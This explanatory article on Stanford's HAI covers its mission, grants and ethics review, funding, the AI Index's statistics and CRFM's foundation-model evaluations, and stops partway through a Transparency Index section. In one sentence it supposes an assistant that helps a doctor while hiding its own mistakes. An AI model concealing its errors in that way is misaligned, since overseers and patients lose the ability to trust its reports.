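# The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI): research, the AI Index and policy influence

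## What the institute is and what it means by "human-centered AI"

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) is an interdisciplinary institute at Stanford University in California. It funds research on artificial intelligence (AI) across the university's seven schools, teaches executives and public officials, advises governments, and publishes the AI Index, an annual report of data on the field. It opened in March 2019 under two directors, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li. Etchemendy, a philosopher and logician, had been Stanford's provost. Li, a computer scientist, had directed the Stanford AI Lab and helped create ImageNet, a database of labeled images that contributed greatly to the rise of modern deep learning.

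In Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), Li and Etchemendy trace the institute to a conversation in Li's driveway in the summer of 2016. Li complained that the people building AI nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering. Few philosophers, historians or behavioral scientists had any influence on the technology, and very few of its makers were women or from underrepresented groups. Li later brought in two Stanford colleagues to develop the idea: James Landay, who studies how people interact with computers, and Christopher Manning, who works on machine learning and linguistics. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) names all four as founders. The institute started with about 200 participating faculty and had already supported roughly 55 research teams, according to Adams in *Stanford University launches the Institute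 for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*.

### Three commitments

HAI defines human-centered AI by three commitments, one for each letter of its name. The H stands for human impact, meaning that researchers should study and forecast how AI affects people and use their findings to steer its development. The A stands for augmentation, meaning that AI applications should make people more capable, not replace them. The I stands for intelligence, and its wording has softened since 2019, when Li and Etchemendy wanted machine intelligence to be as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence. In the current statement, Stanford HAI's *About*, AI need only take inspiration from human intelligence.

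Each commitment draws in different disciplines, as the founders intended. Studying human impact requires economists, lawyers and historians, augmentation requires designers and physicians, and the study of intelligence requires neuroscientists and psychologists. The commitments can also conflict, because a machine with the flexibility of a human mind would be better than today's software at both assisting people and replacing them.

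Human-centered AI overlaps with AI safety and alignment but starts from a different question. Alignment researchers ask whether a system does what people intend, and safety researchers ask more broadly whether people can keep it under control and stop it from doing serious harm. An insurer might buy a claims system that follows every instruction and never resists correction, then dismiss its claims staff. That system would be aligned and under control, but it would fail HAI's second commitment because it replaced people instead of augmenting them. An assistant that makes a doctor faster but hides its own mistakes would augment the doctor while being misaligned.

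The commitment to "augment, not replace" is harder to apply than it looks because it doesn't specify whose work counts. A law firm might adopt a drafting tool that helps its experienced lawyers get through more work. The firm dismisses nobody, but trainees used to write the first drafts, and the next year it hires four trainees instead of ten. The tool augments the experienced lawyers but replaces the six people who would have been hired. The tool's designer doesn't control this outcome, since the firm could have kept hiring ten trainees and taken on more clients.

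HAI's own scholars recognize the difficulty. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs HAI's Digital Economy Lab, co-chaired a National Academies study of AI and work in 2024. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 annual report, the study found that AI can enhance human labor and create valuable new work, but that this outcome "is not guaranteed." In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), Landay proposes moving from user-centered design to "community- and society-centered design," which would have designers consider people beyond the user. On that view, the six missing trainees count, but how to weigh them against clients who now get cheaper legal help remains open. In May 2026, seven years after HAI's launch, Stanford HAI described Landay as still working to define what "human-centered AI" means in practice.

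Augmentation can also fail the person it is supposed to help. A doctor who has the final say may still approve whatever an AI tool suggests. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) gave the example of a decision tool for clinicians. Its developers worry that doctors will rely on it too much, so they adopt "augmenting, not replacing" as their safeguard. The signatories thought ethics reviewers might find this principle insufficient on its own and ask how the design puts it into effect.

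The definition does not forbid anything, at least in the grant rules. In *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, the call for its largest awards, Stanford HAI asked applicants in what ways, "if any," their approach related to its human-centered framework. The selection criteria reward collaboration across disciplines, boldness and the training of future leaders. They encourage teams to span two of the three commitments, but they do not disqualify a project whose product would replace workers. The commitments therefore serve as funding priorities, and the closest thing to a veto is a separate ethics review.

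### Grants and the Ethics and Society Review

Grants are HAI's most direct way to change what researchers do. By late 2026, it had distributed more than $60 million to over 415 faculty members for 600 projects, according to Stanford HAI's *Grants*. Seed grants pay for early, speculative work. In January 2025, Stanford HAI (2025) announced $2.37 million for 32 teams, or about $74,000 each. The larger Hoffman-Yee grants, funded by Michelle Yee and the technology investor Reid Hoffman, give each winning team up to $500,000 in the first year. Those teams then compete for up to $2 million more over two years through a public symposium and a private interview. In November 2026, seven teams working in medicine, science, law and education shared $3.5 million, according to Stanford HAI's *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants*. A committee of Stanford faculty and AI experts judges the proposals. In 2024, 39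 teams expressed interest and six won, according to Stanford HAI.

Many public funders ask applicants to describe the wider impact of their research. But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that the funders' wording emphasizes public benefit, so applicants have little incentive to mention harm. When a British research council asked nanoscientists for a register of risks, most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety. University ethics boards don't cover wider harms either. An institutional review board protects the people who take part in a study, and under US rules it should disregard the long-range effects of applying the results.

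In 2020 a group of Stanford scholars set up the Ethics and Society Review to examine those effects, and HAI made it a condition of funding. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *ESR*. Researchers submit a statement of a page or more with their grant proposal, setting out the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then name principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and show where their own design applies them. HAI first judges the proposals on merit, then sends the ones it wants to fund to the review.

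At least two professors then read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a complementary perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, but applicants never see the score. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry it most. Some teams receive the comments and a favorable recommendation. Others have to reply, by email or in a meeting, until the panel is satisfied that they have a reasonable plan. The panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

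When reviewing an early proposal for AI tutoring systems, the panel asked what specifically would make the tutors more useful for helping teachers than for replacing them. It also asked whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers cited work that places teachers among the workers least likely to lose their jobs to AI. They committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and testing them with diverse groups of students. The panel approved the proposal. A school district could still buy the finished software and hire fewer teachers, because the researchers' commitments don't bind buyers.

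In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked for a reply on all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panelists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants, of whom 23 replied. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. These figures are imprecise because so few people replied, and the journal version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58%. In interviews with researchers from 15 projects, only four interviewees could name a specific change. One of them had rewritten the guiding question of a study of buildings to put privacy first.

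The evaluation has other weaknesses, most of which Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody had measured the researchers' habits beforehand, and a few had applied to HAI because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The people who designed the review also wrote the evaluation, although they brought in outsiders for the interviews. More than a third of the researchers whose proposals the panel did not send back would take part again only if they had to. A medical researcher complained that the review had not helped with the hardest part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that the review, which requires about a page of writing, gets researchers to consider risks they had missed and occasionally to change a design. The evidence does not show whether the finished projects did less harm.

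HAI still requires the review before it releases money. By November 2024 the panel had considered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers. HAI reported that bias came up in 80% of its projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The Stanford Daily reported that researchers elsewhere at Stanford have voluntarily asked for reviews.

### Criticism at the launch

Li had founded the institute partly because too narrow a group of people was building AI. Within days of the opening, critics made the same complaint about HAI. More than 100 of the 121 faculty members in the first announcement appeared to be white, and most of the 121 were men, according to Quartz's *Stanford's new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech's biggest problems*. Chad Loder, a cybersecurity executive, noticed that no one on the faculty page was Black. After a Gizmodo reporter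 asked Stanford about this, the institute quickly added Juliana Bidadanure, a philosopher who had spoken at the opening event, according to *Stanford's New Institute to Ensure AI Is 'Representative of Humanity'*. Gizmodo counted 72 white men among 114 people. These counts are rough, but corrections are unlikely to change the overall pattern.

Rumman Chowdhury, who then led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, told Quartz that women and people of color had studied the harms of AI for years. She feared that a sudden fashion for "human-centric AI" in Silicon Valley would erase their contribution.

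HAI conceded the main point, telling Gizmodo that "we're not where we should be." It called diversity a top priority in its plan to recruit 20 new faculty and pointed to its partnership with AI4ALL, a nonprofit that introduces students from underrepresented groups to the field. It told Quartz that the problem would take years to fix. The student program had grown to nearly 100 participants from 11 countries by the 2025 annual report. The institute also made prominent appointments, including the language researcher Yejin Choi in 2025. But the annual report contains no breakdown of the faculty by race or sex, so readers can't use it to check whether the faculty as a whole became more representative.

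### Who pays

Higher Ed Dive, citing The Washington Post, reported in 2019 that Stanford hoped to raise more than $1 billion for HAI to cover research, events, computing power and recruitment. Most members of the first advisory council came from the technology industry and the firms that invest in it. Hoffman chaired the council, and the other 16 members included Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Jeff Dean of Google, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and investors such as Jim Breyer and Neil Shen. John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, was the only member whom Adams listed with a university affiliation. Hennessy said in 2026 that the council would help find and secure the resources HAI needs.

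Stanford HAI published these accounts for the 2025 fiscal year:

| | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Income: gifts and other income | $30,265,699 | 83.5% |
| Income: endowment payouts | $4,623,323 | 12.5% |
| Income: sponsored research | $1,358,114 | 4% |
| **Total income** | **$36,247,137** | |
| Spending: research | $12,559,104 | 36.5% |
| Spending: operations | $10,537,567 | 30.5% |
| Spending: community and programs | $7,902,950 | 23% |
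| Spending: faculty fellows and research scholars | $3,517,466 | 10% |
| **Total spending** | **$34,517,087** | |

HAI's Hoffman-Yee, seed and cloud-credit grants came to $5.7 million, about a sixth of its spending. If the endowment pays out around 5% a year, a common rate at universities, it holds roughly $90 million. That is a solid base, but it is far from $1 billion and leaves the institute dependent on new gifts each year.

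It is harder to establish who gives to HAI and on what terms. HAI names Hoffman and Yee, and the titles of its professorships point to other benefactors. Choi holds a chair named for the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, and Brynjolfsson holds one named for Akiko Yamazaki and Jerry Yang, a member of the first advisory council. HAI also names some of its corporate affiliates, including IBM and Accenture, the founding member. It reports that its industry programs secured $22 million for research projects and collaborations in 2024–25, but does not show how much of that appears in the accounts as gifts. The annual report does not list donors with the amounts they gave, or describe the conditions attached to their gifts.

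Critics of industry funding can argue that donors shape research by choosing which topics to pay for, even if no one falsifies results. Researchers who need the next gift may also avoid questions that would embarrass the donor. An institute that hopes to raise $1 billion from people with technology fortunes has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with them. HAI's record gives some support to the concern about topics. Its affiliate program backed more than 50 projects in 2024–25, in areas such as financial technology, insurance and marketing, and one of the resulting papers concerns statistical arbitrage, a trading strategy. These subjects are closer to commerce than to the institute's mission of improving the human condition.

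Some evidence counts against the charge that donors buy HAI's conclusions. Faculty and AI experts choose the Hoffman-Yee winners, every grant goes through the ethics review, and the published terms of the 2026 awards give donors no right to approve findings. HAI researchers have also done work that technology companies had little reason to welcome. The institute's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores AI developers on how much they disclose, and HAI scholars contributed to a report that informed California's 2025 law on advanced AI. This evidence is weaker against the subtler charge that donors influence which questions HAI studies, since an institute can publish unwelcome findings on some questions and never take up others. Testing that charge would require comparing projects by funder, but the public accounts do not identify the funders behind most of HAI's income.

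### Leadership and centers since the merger

The Stanford AI Lab, which dates from 1963, joined HAI in 2025. In May 2026 HAI merged with Stanford Data Science, a university initiative with its own research centers and a supercomputer called Marlowe, and the combined organization kept the HAI name. Landay argued that problems such as health care delivery need large, often sensitive datasets and teams of 20 to 30 people, including professional engineers, while a traditional laboratory might have five people.

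Landay had been one of three co-directors, with Li and Etchemendy, and now directs HAI alone. Russell Wald remains executive director. Li, who also founded the company World Labs, keeps the title of founding director, co-chairs the advisory council with Hennessy, and advises Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, on AI. Etchemendy stays on as a senior fellow and adviser. Emmanuel Candès, the statistician who launched Stanford Data Science, became an associate director in charge of computing resources.

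Much of HAI's work happens in centers with their own leaders. Besides CRFM, the AI Lab and the Digital Economy Lab, HAI lists RAISE Health, a joint venture with Stanford Medicine on the responsible use of AI in research and patient care. It also lists the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab, which builds evidence and software for government. The One Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence publishes periodic assessments of the field, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review explains new technologies to the public and private sectors. The Open Virtual Assistant Lab works on more reliable language-model assistants, and the Golub Capital Social Impact Lab develops digital tools for social programs. HAI also lists the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which develops techniques for building trustworthy systems. This is a different organization from the Center for AI Safety, the San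 Francisco nonprofit known for warning about human extinction from AI. In 2026 HAI added the AI+Orgs Lab under Melissa Valentine, who studies work and organizations.

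## What the AI Index counts and how far to trust it

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose expert panels report only every few years. The Index first appeared in 2017, two years before HAI opened, and later moved to the institute. The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), covers research, performance, business, science, medicine, education, law and public opinion in more than 400 pages.

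An 18-person steering committee, chaired by Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, oversees the AI Index. An editor-in-chief and a research manager produce the report with five affiliated and student researchers. The team collects only some of the data itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, supplies data on models and chips. LinkedIn and Lightcast provide labor market data, GitHub provides data on open-source software, and the consulting firm McKinsey surveys businesses.

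The AI Index team takes test scores from public leaderboards and from the companies that built the models. It assumes that the companies' scores are accurate, although Stanford HAI notes that some models do worse when outsiders test them. The reliability of each figure therefore depends on who supplied it.

### Notable models and what they cost

Companies built 91% of "notable" AI models in 2025, or 93 of the 102 that Epoch's staff sorted by sector. Universities built two on their own and five together with companies. Epoch's staff choose notable models by hand, looking for advances in the state of the art, historical significance or many citations.

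The notable list includes only models that Epoch considers important. Epoch also keeps a much broader count of documented models, which includes 666 from Europe and Central Asia up to 2025, 229 of them from the United Kingdom. Europe has two on the notable list for 2025. A university model for a narrow scientific task can easily make the broad list and miss the notable one. The 91% is therefore a share of notable models only, and it doesn't mean that academics have almost stopped building models.

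The counts also change after publication because Epoch keeps adding older models to its database. The 2025 edition credited the United States with 40 notable models in 2024. The 2026 edition lists 59 US models for 2025 and calls this a decline, so the figure for 2024 must have risen to at least 60. This makes it unsafe to compare numbers from different editions.

Training costs are harder to determine because developers rarely publish them. The basic estimate multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price per chip. Meta reported that training its Llama 3.1 405B model took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The 2025 edition estimated the cost at around $170 million, which implies a price of roughly $5.50 per chip-hour. The Chinese company DeepSeek assumed $2 per chip-hour when it estimated the cost of training its V3 model on a restricted version of the same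 chip. At that price, Meta's training run would have cost about $62 million.

Both prices are defensible, since the cost of computing depends on whether a company owns its chips or rents them, and on what terms. But the choice of price changes the estimated cost almost threefold, even when the chip-hours are known. The calculation also leaves out salaries, failed runs and the experiments before the final run.

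For many leading models the chip-hours aren't known either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld the training time and size of several of their largest models. Epoch then estimates the computation from the hardware, or from the model's design and training data, or, if neither is possible, from the model's test scores. Carbon emissions estimates have similar problems. The Index's figure of 72,816 tons for training xAI's Grok 4 also depends on assumptions about the electricity supply.

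### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It lists 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. Human editors review each submission, which improves the quality of the records but slows the work. The database also overrepresents prominent cases and those covered by English-language media, as Stanford HAI acknowledges.

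The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from news in many languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the other database recorded in all of 2025. Both counts rose sharply, which makes it less likely that the increase is just the result of one group of editors becoming more diligent. But both depend on news coverage, and journalists now pay far more attention to AI.

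In McKinsey's survey of businesses, which doesn't rely on the press, the share of organizations that reported an AI incident was 8% in both years. Among those that had incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that the problem worsened for a minority of firms, although the group is small and the survey excludes China.

A simple count also gives every incident the same weight, however many people it hurt. The cases in the 2026 edition include a wave of fake websites that imitated the bankrupt retailer Joann Fabrics and stole customers' card details, and a chatbot, Grok, that praised Hitler. Nor is the count adjusted for how much people use AI. If use doubled while incidents rose by 55%, the risk per use would have fallen. The 362 incidents are good evidence that reported harms are increasing, but they don't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous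 to use.

### Ranking countries and counting laws

The Global AI Vibrancy Tool combines many indicators into a score for each of 36 countries. Users can change the weights, and it makes sense to do so because there is no objective way to decide how much a patent should count relative to a data center.

A simplified ranking based on two of the Index's indicators shows how much the weights matter. In 2025 the United States produced 59 notable models, China 35 and South Korea 8. Between 2016 and 2025 the United States passed 25 AI laws, China 1 and South Korea 17. In the scores below, the leading country on each indicator gets 100 and the others get a proportional share.

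| | Models score | Laws score | Equal weights | 75% models, 25% laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| China | 59 | 4 | 32 | 45 |
| South Korea | 14 | 68 | 41 | 27 |

South Korea comes second with equal weights, and China comes second if models count for three-quarters. The two countries swap places when the weight on models passes about 58%. The United States leads in both cases. The position of a country in the middle of a ranking may depend mainly on how the weights were set.

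The choice of indicators is also a judgment. Many AI laws could be a sign of an active government or a burden on developers, and giving a higher score for more laws means choosing the first interpretation.

The counts of laws are rough. For the G20 countries, an automated system searches legislative websites, a language model classifies what it finds, and the Index team checks the results. For US states, the team mainly searches for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the final text of bills. It found 150 new state laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020. A law that mentions AI in passing can count as much as one that regulates it in detail, and Stanford HAI warns that the number of laws does not show how significant they are.

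### The gap in safety reporting

The responsible AI chapter contains one of the Index's most useful comparisons. The team took seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and checked whether their developers had published results on two sets of nine benchmarks, or standard tests. The first set measures capabilities such as mathematics, science and programming. The second covers safety and responsible AI:

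- BBQ tests for social bias.
- HarmBench, StrongREJECT and Toxic WildChat deal with harmful requests and toxic content.
- WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and Cybench tests hacking skills.
- SimpleQA tests factual accuracy.
- MakeMePay and MakeMeSay test whether a model can manipulate someone.

With seven models and nine tests, each set has 63 possible results. Developers had published 36 of the capability results but only five of the safety results. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, one was for GPT-5.2 and one was for Mistral 3 Large. The other four models had no safety results, and one of them, Grok 4.1, had no capability results either.

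The comparison shows that outsiders can't use these tests to compare how safe the leading models are, not that the companies skipped safety testing. Developers run their own evaluations and hire people to attack their models, as Stanford HAI points out, but they seldom report the results on a common scale. A company that replaced StrongREJECT with a harder internal test would have the same blank entry as one that tested nothing.

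Some of the blanks may be due to the choice of tests. BBQ dates from 2021, and fairness is hard to capture in a single score because a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. Even a complete table wouldn't clearly separate the models. When HAI's own researchers ran a set of safety tests on many models, most of the recent ones scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1.

### Did China catch up?

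The April 2026 edition reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed," with the best American model ahead by 2.7%. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), HAI's summary for general readers, said that China had nearly erased any US lead. The 2.7% figure comes from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464.

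The percentage is close to meaningless because Arena's scale has no natural zero. If every score were 1,000 points lower, the models would be exactly as good as before, but the same 39-point lead would become 8.4%. The meaningful measure is the difference in points. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400))), which is a small but real advantage.

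The gap also did not narrow steadily. In February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 trailed the best American model by only five points. A year later, when HAI announced that the gap had closed, it was wider than that.

Votes are a limited measure of ability because people may prefer a longer or more stylish answer to a correct one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which the Index discusses, Singh and colleagues argue that developers could privately test several versions of a model, and that extra data from Arena improves their scores there. A model's lead may therefore come partly from its developer's preparation for Arena.

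By December 2026, newer models had replaced the ones in this comparison. That month, machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" that the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

Raschka's figure and the Index's don't contradict each other. The Index used users' votes to compare the best models of two countries, whether open or closed. Raschka compared open models with closed ones, using benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka also expressed the gap in time, and a small difference in scores can amount to several months if progress is slow.

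The top American score on Arena rose by 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, China's 39-point deficit was equal to about five months of progress. The best open-weight model in the 2026 edition, GLM-5, was 49 points behind, or between six and seven months. These conversions are too crude to show that open models have since caught up by three months, but they do show that the same gap can be described as both "effectively closed" and "several months behind".

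### Young workers and the "canaries" study

The 2026 edition reports that employment among US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from 2024, while employment of older developers kept growing. The best-known evidence for this pattern is "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), a paper from HAI's Digital Economy Lab by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It follows millions of workers using monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company.

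The researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work generative AI could do, then compared employment across age groups. They compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm and month to remove anything that affects all of a firm's workers equally, such as a fall in sales. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations still had a 13% relative decline in employment after generative AI spread, a figure revised to 16% in November 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline.

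The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The researchers found no similar decline in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their work. This is some of the best evidence that HAI's distinction between augmenting and replacing people matters in practice, although the researchers did not assign AI use at random.

One of skeptics' two main objections concerns timing. Young developers' employment began to fall around late 2022, when ChatGPT was new and few firms had reorganized around it. Rising interest rates and technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic could also explain the fall. Comparing jobs within a firm controls for these factors only if they affected junior programmers and their colleagues equally, and a firm short of money may well stop hiring juniors first.

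The other objection is that the wider economy shows little sign of disruption. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the US labor market had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. This finding is compatible with the Stanford result because young workers in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Together, the two studies make it plausible that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but they do not support claims of mass unemployment. In October 2026, HAI presented dashboards from the Digital Economy Lab that track employment as AI spreads, which should help show whether the pattern persists.

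The 2026 edition of the Index measures the fall of nearly 20% among young developers from 2024, but the 2025 study, which also found a fall of nearly 20%, measured it from a peak in late 2022. The later starting date makes the decline look much faster. Unless newer data justify it, the earlier date is safer to use.

The Index reports that 73% of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. The figures match a Pew Research Center survey of US adults and AI experts conducted in 2024, before much of the evidence above existed. The experts know more about AI, but they also work in a field that benefits from it.

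### Independence, reach and errors

Stanford HAI (2026) describes the Index as independent and says its mission is to provide "unbiased, rigorously vetted" data. Five of the 18 committee members have ties to companies that build or use AI. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, James Manyika at Google and Terah Lyons at JPMorgan Chase, while Juan Carlos Niebles and Yoav Shoham combine Stanford posts with roles at Salesforce and AI21 Labs. The six members who joined in January 2026 came from universities and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, so the industry's share of the committee fell.

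These ties create a conflict of interest, since the Index ranks products made by some of its advisers' employers. A less visible conflict exists inside the university. Brynjolfsson, who sits on the committee, wrote the "canaries" study with two other researchers, and all three contributed to the economy chapter. Still, the 2026 edition includes findings unflattering to AI companies, such as gaps in their safety reporting and a fall in the average transparency score from 58 to 40 out of 100. Nothing in it suggests that an adviser changed a number to suit an employer. Companies are more likely to influence what the Index measures, because the team can most easily use data that companies already collect.

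Ordinary mistakes are a more immediate problem. Lynch gives the share of people using generative AI in the United Arab Emirates as 54%, while the full report gives 64%. The research chapter counts 81 of 102 notable models as released without their training code. A later chapter cites that discussion to support a claim that over 90% of industry's notable models were released without it. Industry had 93 notable models, so the share would be only 87% even if all 81 came from industry.

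The most serious slip is Stanford HAI's claim that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of math problems, are invalid. The chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50," which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. That share is little evidence about the thousands of other questions. According to the same passage, the method's precision reached 84%, which is exactly 42 out of 50, so the chart probably presents a count as a percentage.

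Errors like these can spread widely. The 2025 edition generated 440 news stories in its first week, and HAI says that governments, companies and research institutions rely on the report. A journalist or official who takes one number from the summary will rarely see the footnote that qualifies it. Readers can check the Index, because HAI publishes the raw data behind its public charts and describes many of its methods in an appendix.

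## How Stanford defined, tested and scored foundation models

CRFM, HAI's center for foundation models, coined the term "foundation model." Led by the computer scientist Percy Liang, it tests AI models, grades the companies that build them and studies the risks of letting anyone download the models. It makes its own measurements, while the AI Index mostly collects those made by others.

### The term "foundation model"

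The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report of more than 200 pages by over 100 researchers. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Most such models learn from unlabeled data, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. A software company might then train one a little further to summarize patients' records.

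Large language models, which work with text, are the best-known foundation models, but Midjourney's image generator is one too. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, so it loses that label as better models appear. Small models such as IBM's Granite 3.3 are foundation models but were never frontier models. The 2021 definition doesn't say how broad the training data must be, so researchers could reasonably disagree about whether a model trained only on protein sequences but used for dozens of purposes in biology is a foundation model.

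Some researchers disliked the word "foundation" from the start. At CRFM's launch workshop Jitendra Malik, who studies computer vision at Berkeley, called the models "castles in the air" because they learned language without any experience of the physical world. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued that the models were a poor foundation for AI because they were unreliable. Others suspected Stanford of putting its own brand on technology that companies had largely built.

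The report addresses part of this criticism in advance. It describes a foundation model as unfinished, a common base for other systems, and warns that a badly built foundation leads to disaster. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knew how sound these foundations were. This answers the charge of overpraise better than the charge of branding, since a word can flatter whatever its inventors meant by it. But the metaphor does describe a real problem, because thousands of products that rely on one model can all inherit its faults.

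### HELM: the same tests for every model

In 2022 developers mostly chose their own tests, so outsiders could rarely compare two models directly. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues tried to fix this with *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM. They began by choosing scenarios, each combining a task, a kind of text and a language. The 16 core scenarios included judging whether an English film review is favorable, answering questions and summarizing news.

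The researchers then chose seven metrics, because an accurate model can still be unsuitable. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. A robust model still interprets a film review correctly after someone adds typing errors. To test fairness, the researchers changed details such as a text's dialect and checked whether accuracy fell. They also measured accuracy, social bias, toxic language and efficiency.

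Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) tested 30 models from 12 organizations on the same questions, with the same style of prompt. Before HELM, published results for the average model covered 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the average to 96%.

Identical test conditions can still favor some models over others. On one multiple-choice test, Meta's OPT model scored 79% when the researchers presented each answer separately, but 30% when they listed the answers together; guessing would score 25%. HELM made comparisons much fairer, but a ranking still partly reflects how well each model handles the chosen format.

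CRFM has since extended the method to image models, safety and audio models. Its image leaderboard, from 2023, rates qualities such as originality and bias as well as how closely a picture matches its description. The safety leaderboard, from 2024, combines five tests on subjects such as violence, fraud and harassment. One test measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, so that a model can't come first by refusing everything. The audio leaderboard, from 2025, covers ten aspects, including emotion detection and fairness between speakers. The researchers also tested simple systems that turn speech into text and pass it to a language model, and one of these beat most of the specialized audio models.

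CRFM researchers also helped build a taxonomy of 314 AI risks from the policies of governments and companies.

Other Stanford researchers tested finished products. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. LexisNexis said its own data showed a much lower rate. Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product for general legal research, and the researchers then added the right one.

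### How the Transparency Index works

HELM can't show where a model's training data came from or who labeled it, because only the developer knows. In June 2023 CRFM researchers graded ten developers against the draft EU AI Act and found that none fully met its requirements. That October they launched the broader Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) with colleagues at Princeton and MIT.

The FMTI consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about a company and its flagship model. Each is worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources that went into the model, such as data, labor and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern its use after release.

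In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. Since 2024 they have asked companies to submit reports, which can include facts that were not public before. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to report. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team compiled the reports from public sources with help from an AI agent.

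Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 answers independently. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could correct them or disclose more. This stage raised the average score by almost ten points, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

To earn the point for one 2025 indicator, a company that collects data from the web must name its crawler, the program that copies the pages, and explain how sites can opt out. It must also say whether and how the crawler respects robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should avoid, but no one has to show that the crawler obeys the file in practice. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM names IBMCrawlerBot and says that sites can opt out through robots.txt.

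### Did companies become more secretive?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, which HAI reports as 40. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta, which led the first edition, fell from 60 to 31 in a year.

Much of the rise in 2024 came from new disclosures. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Without these disclosures, the mean score would have been about 41, only slightly above the 2023 figure.

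Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported the 2025 fall, which is harder to interpret because the team had changed the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Many of the revised ones were stricter. For example, a vague list of what a model can do no longer earned a point. Wan and colleagues say the fall could reflect changes in the indicators, the companies and the ways of gathering evidence, as well as less disclosure, but they don't estimate how much each contributed.

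The published scores allow a rough check:

| Companies | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that were scored (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 | −6 |
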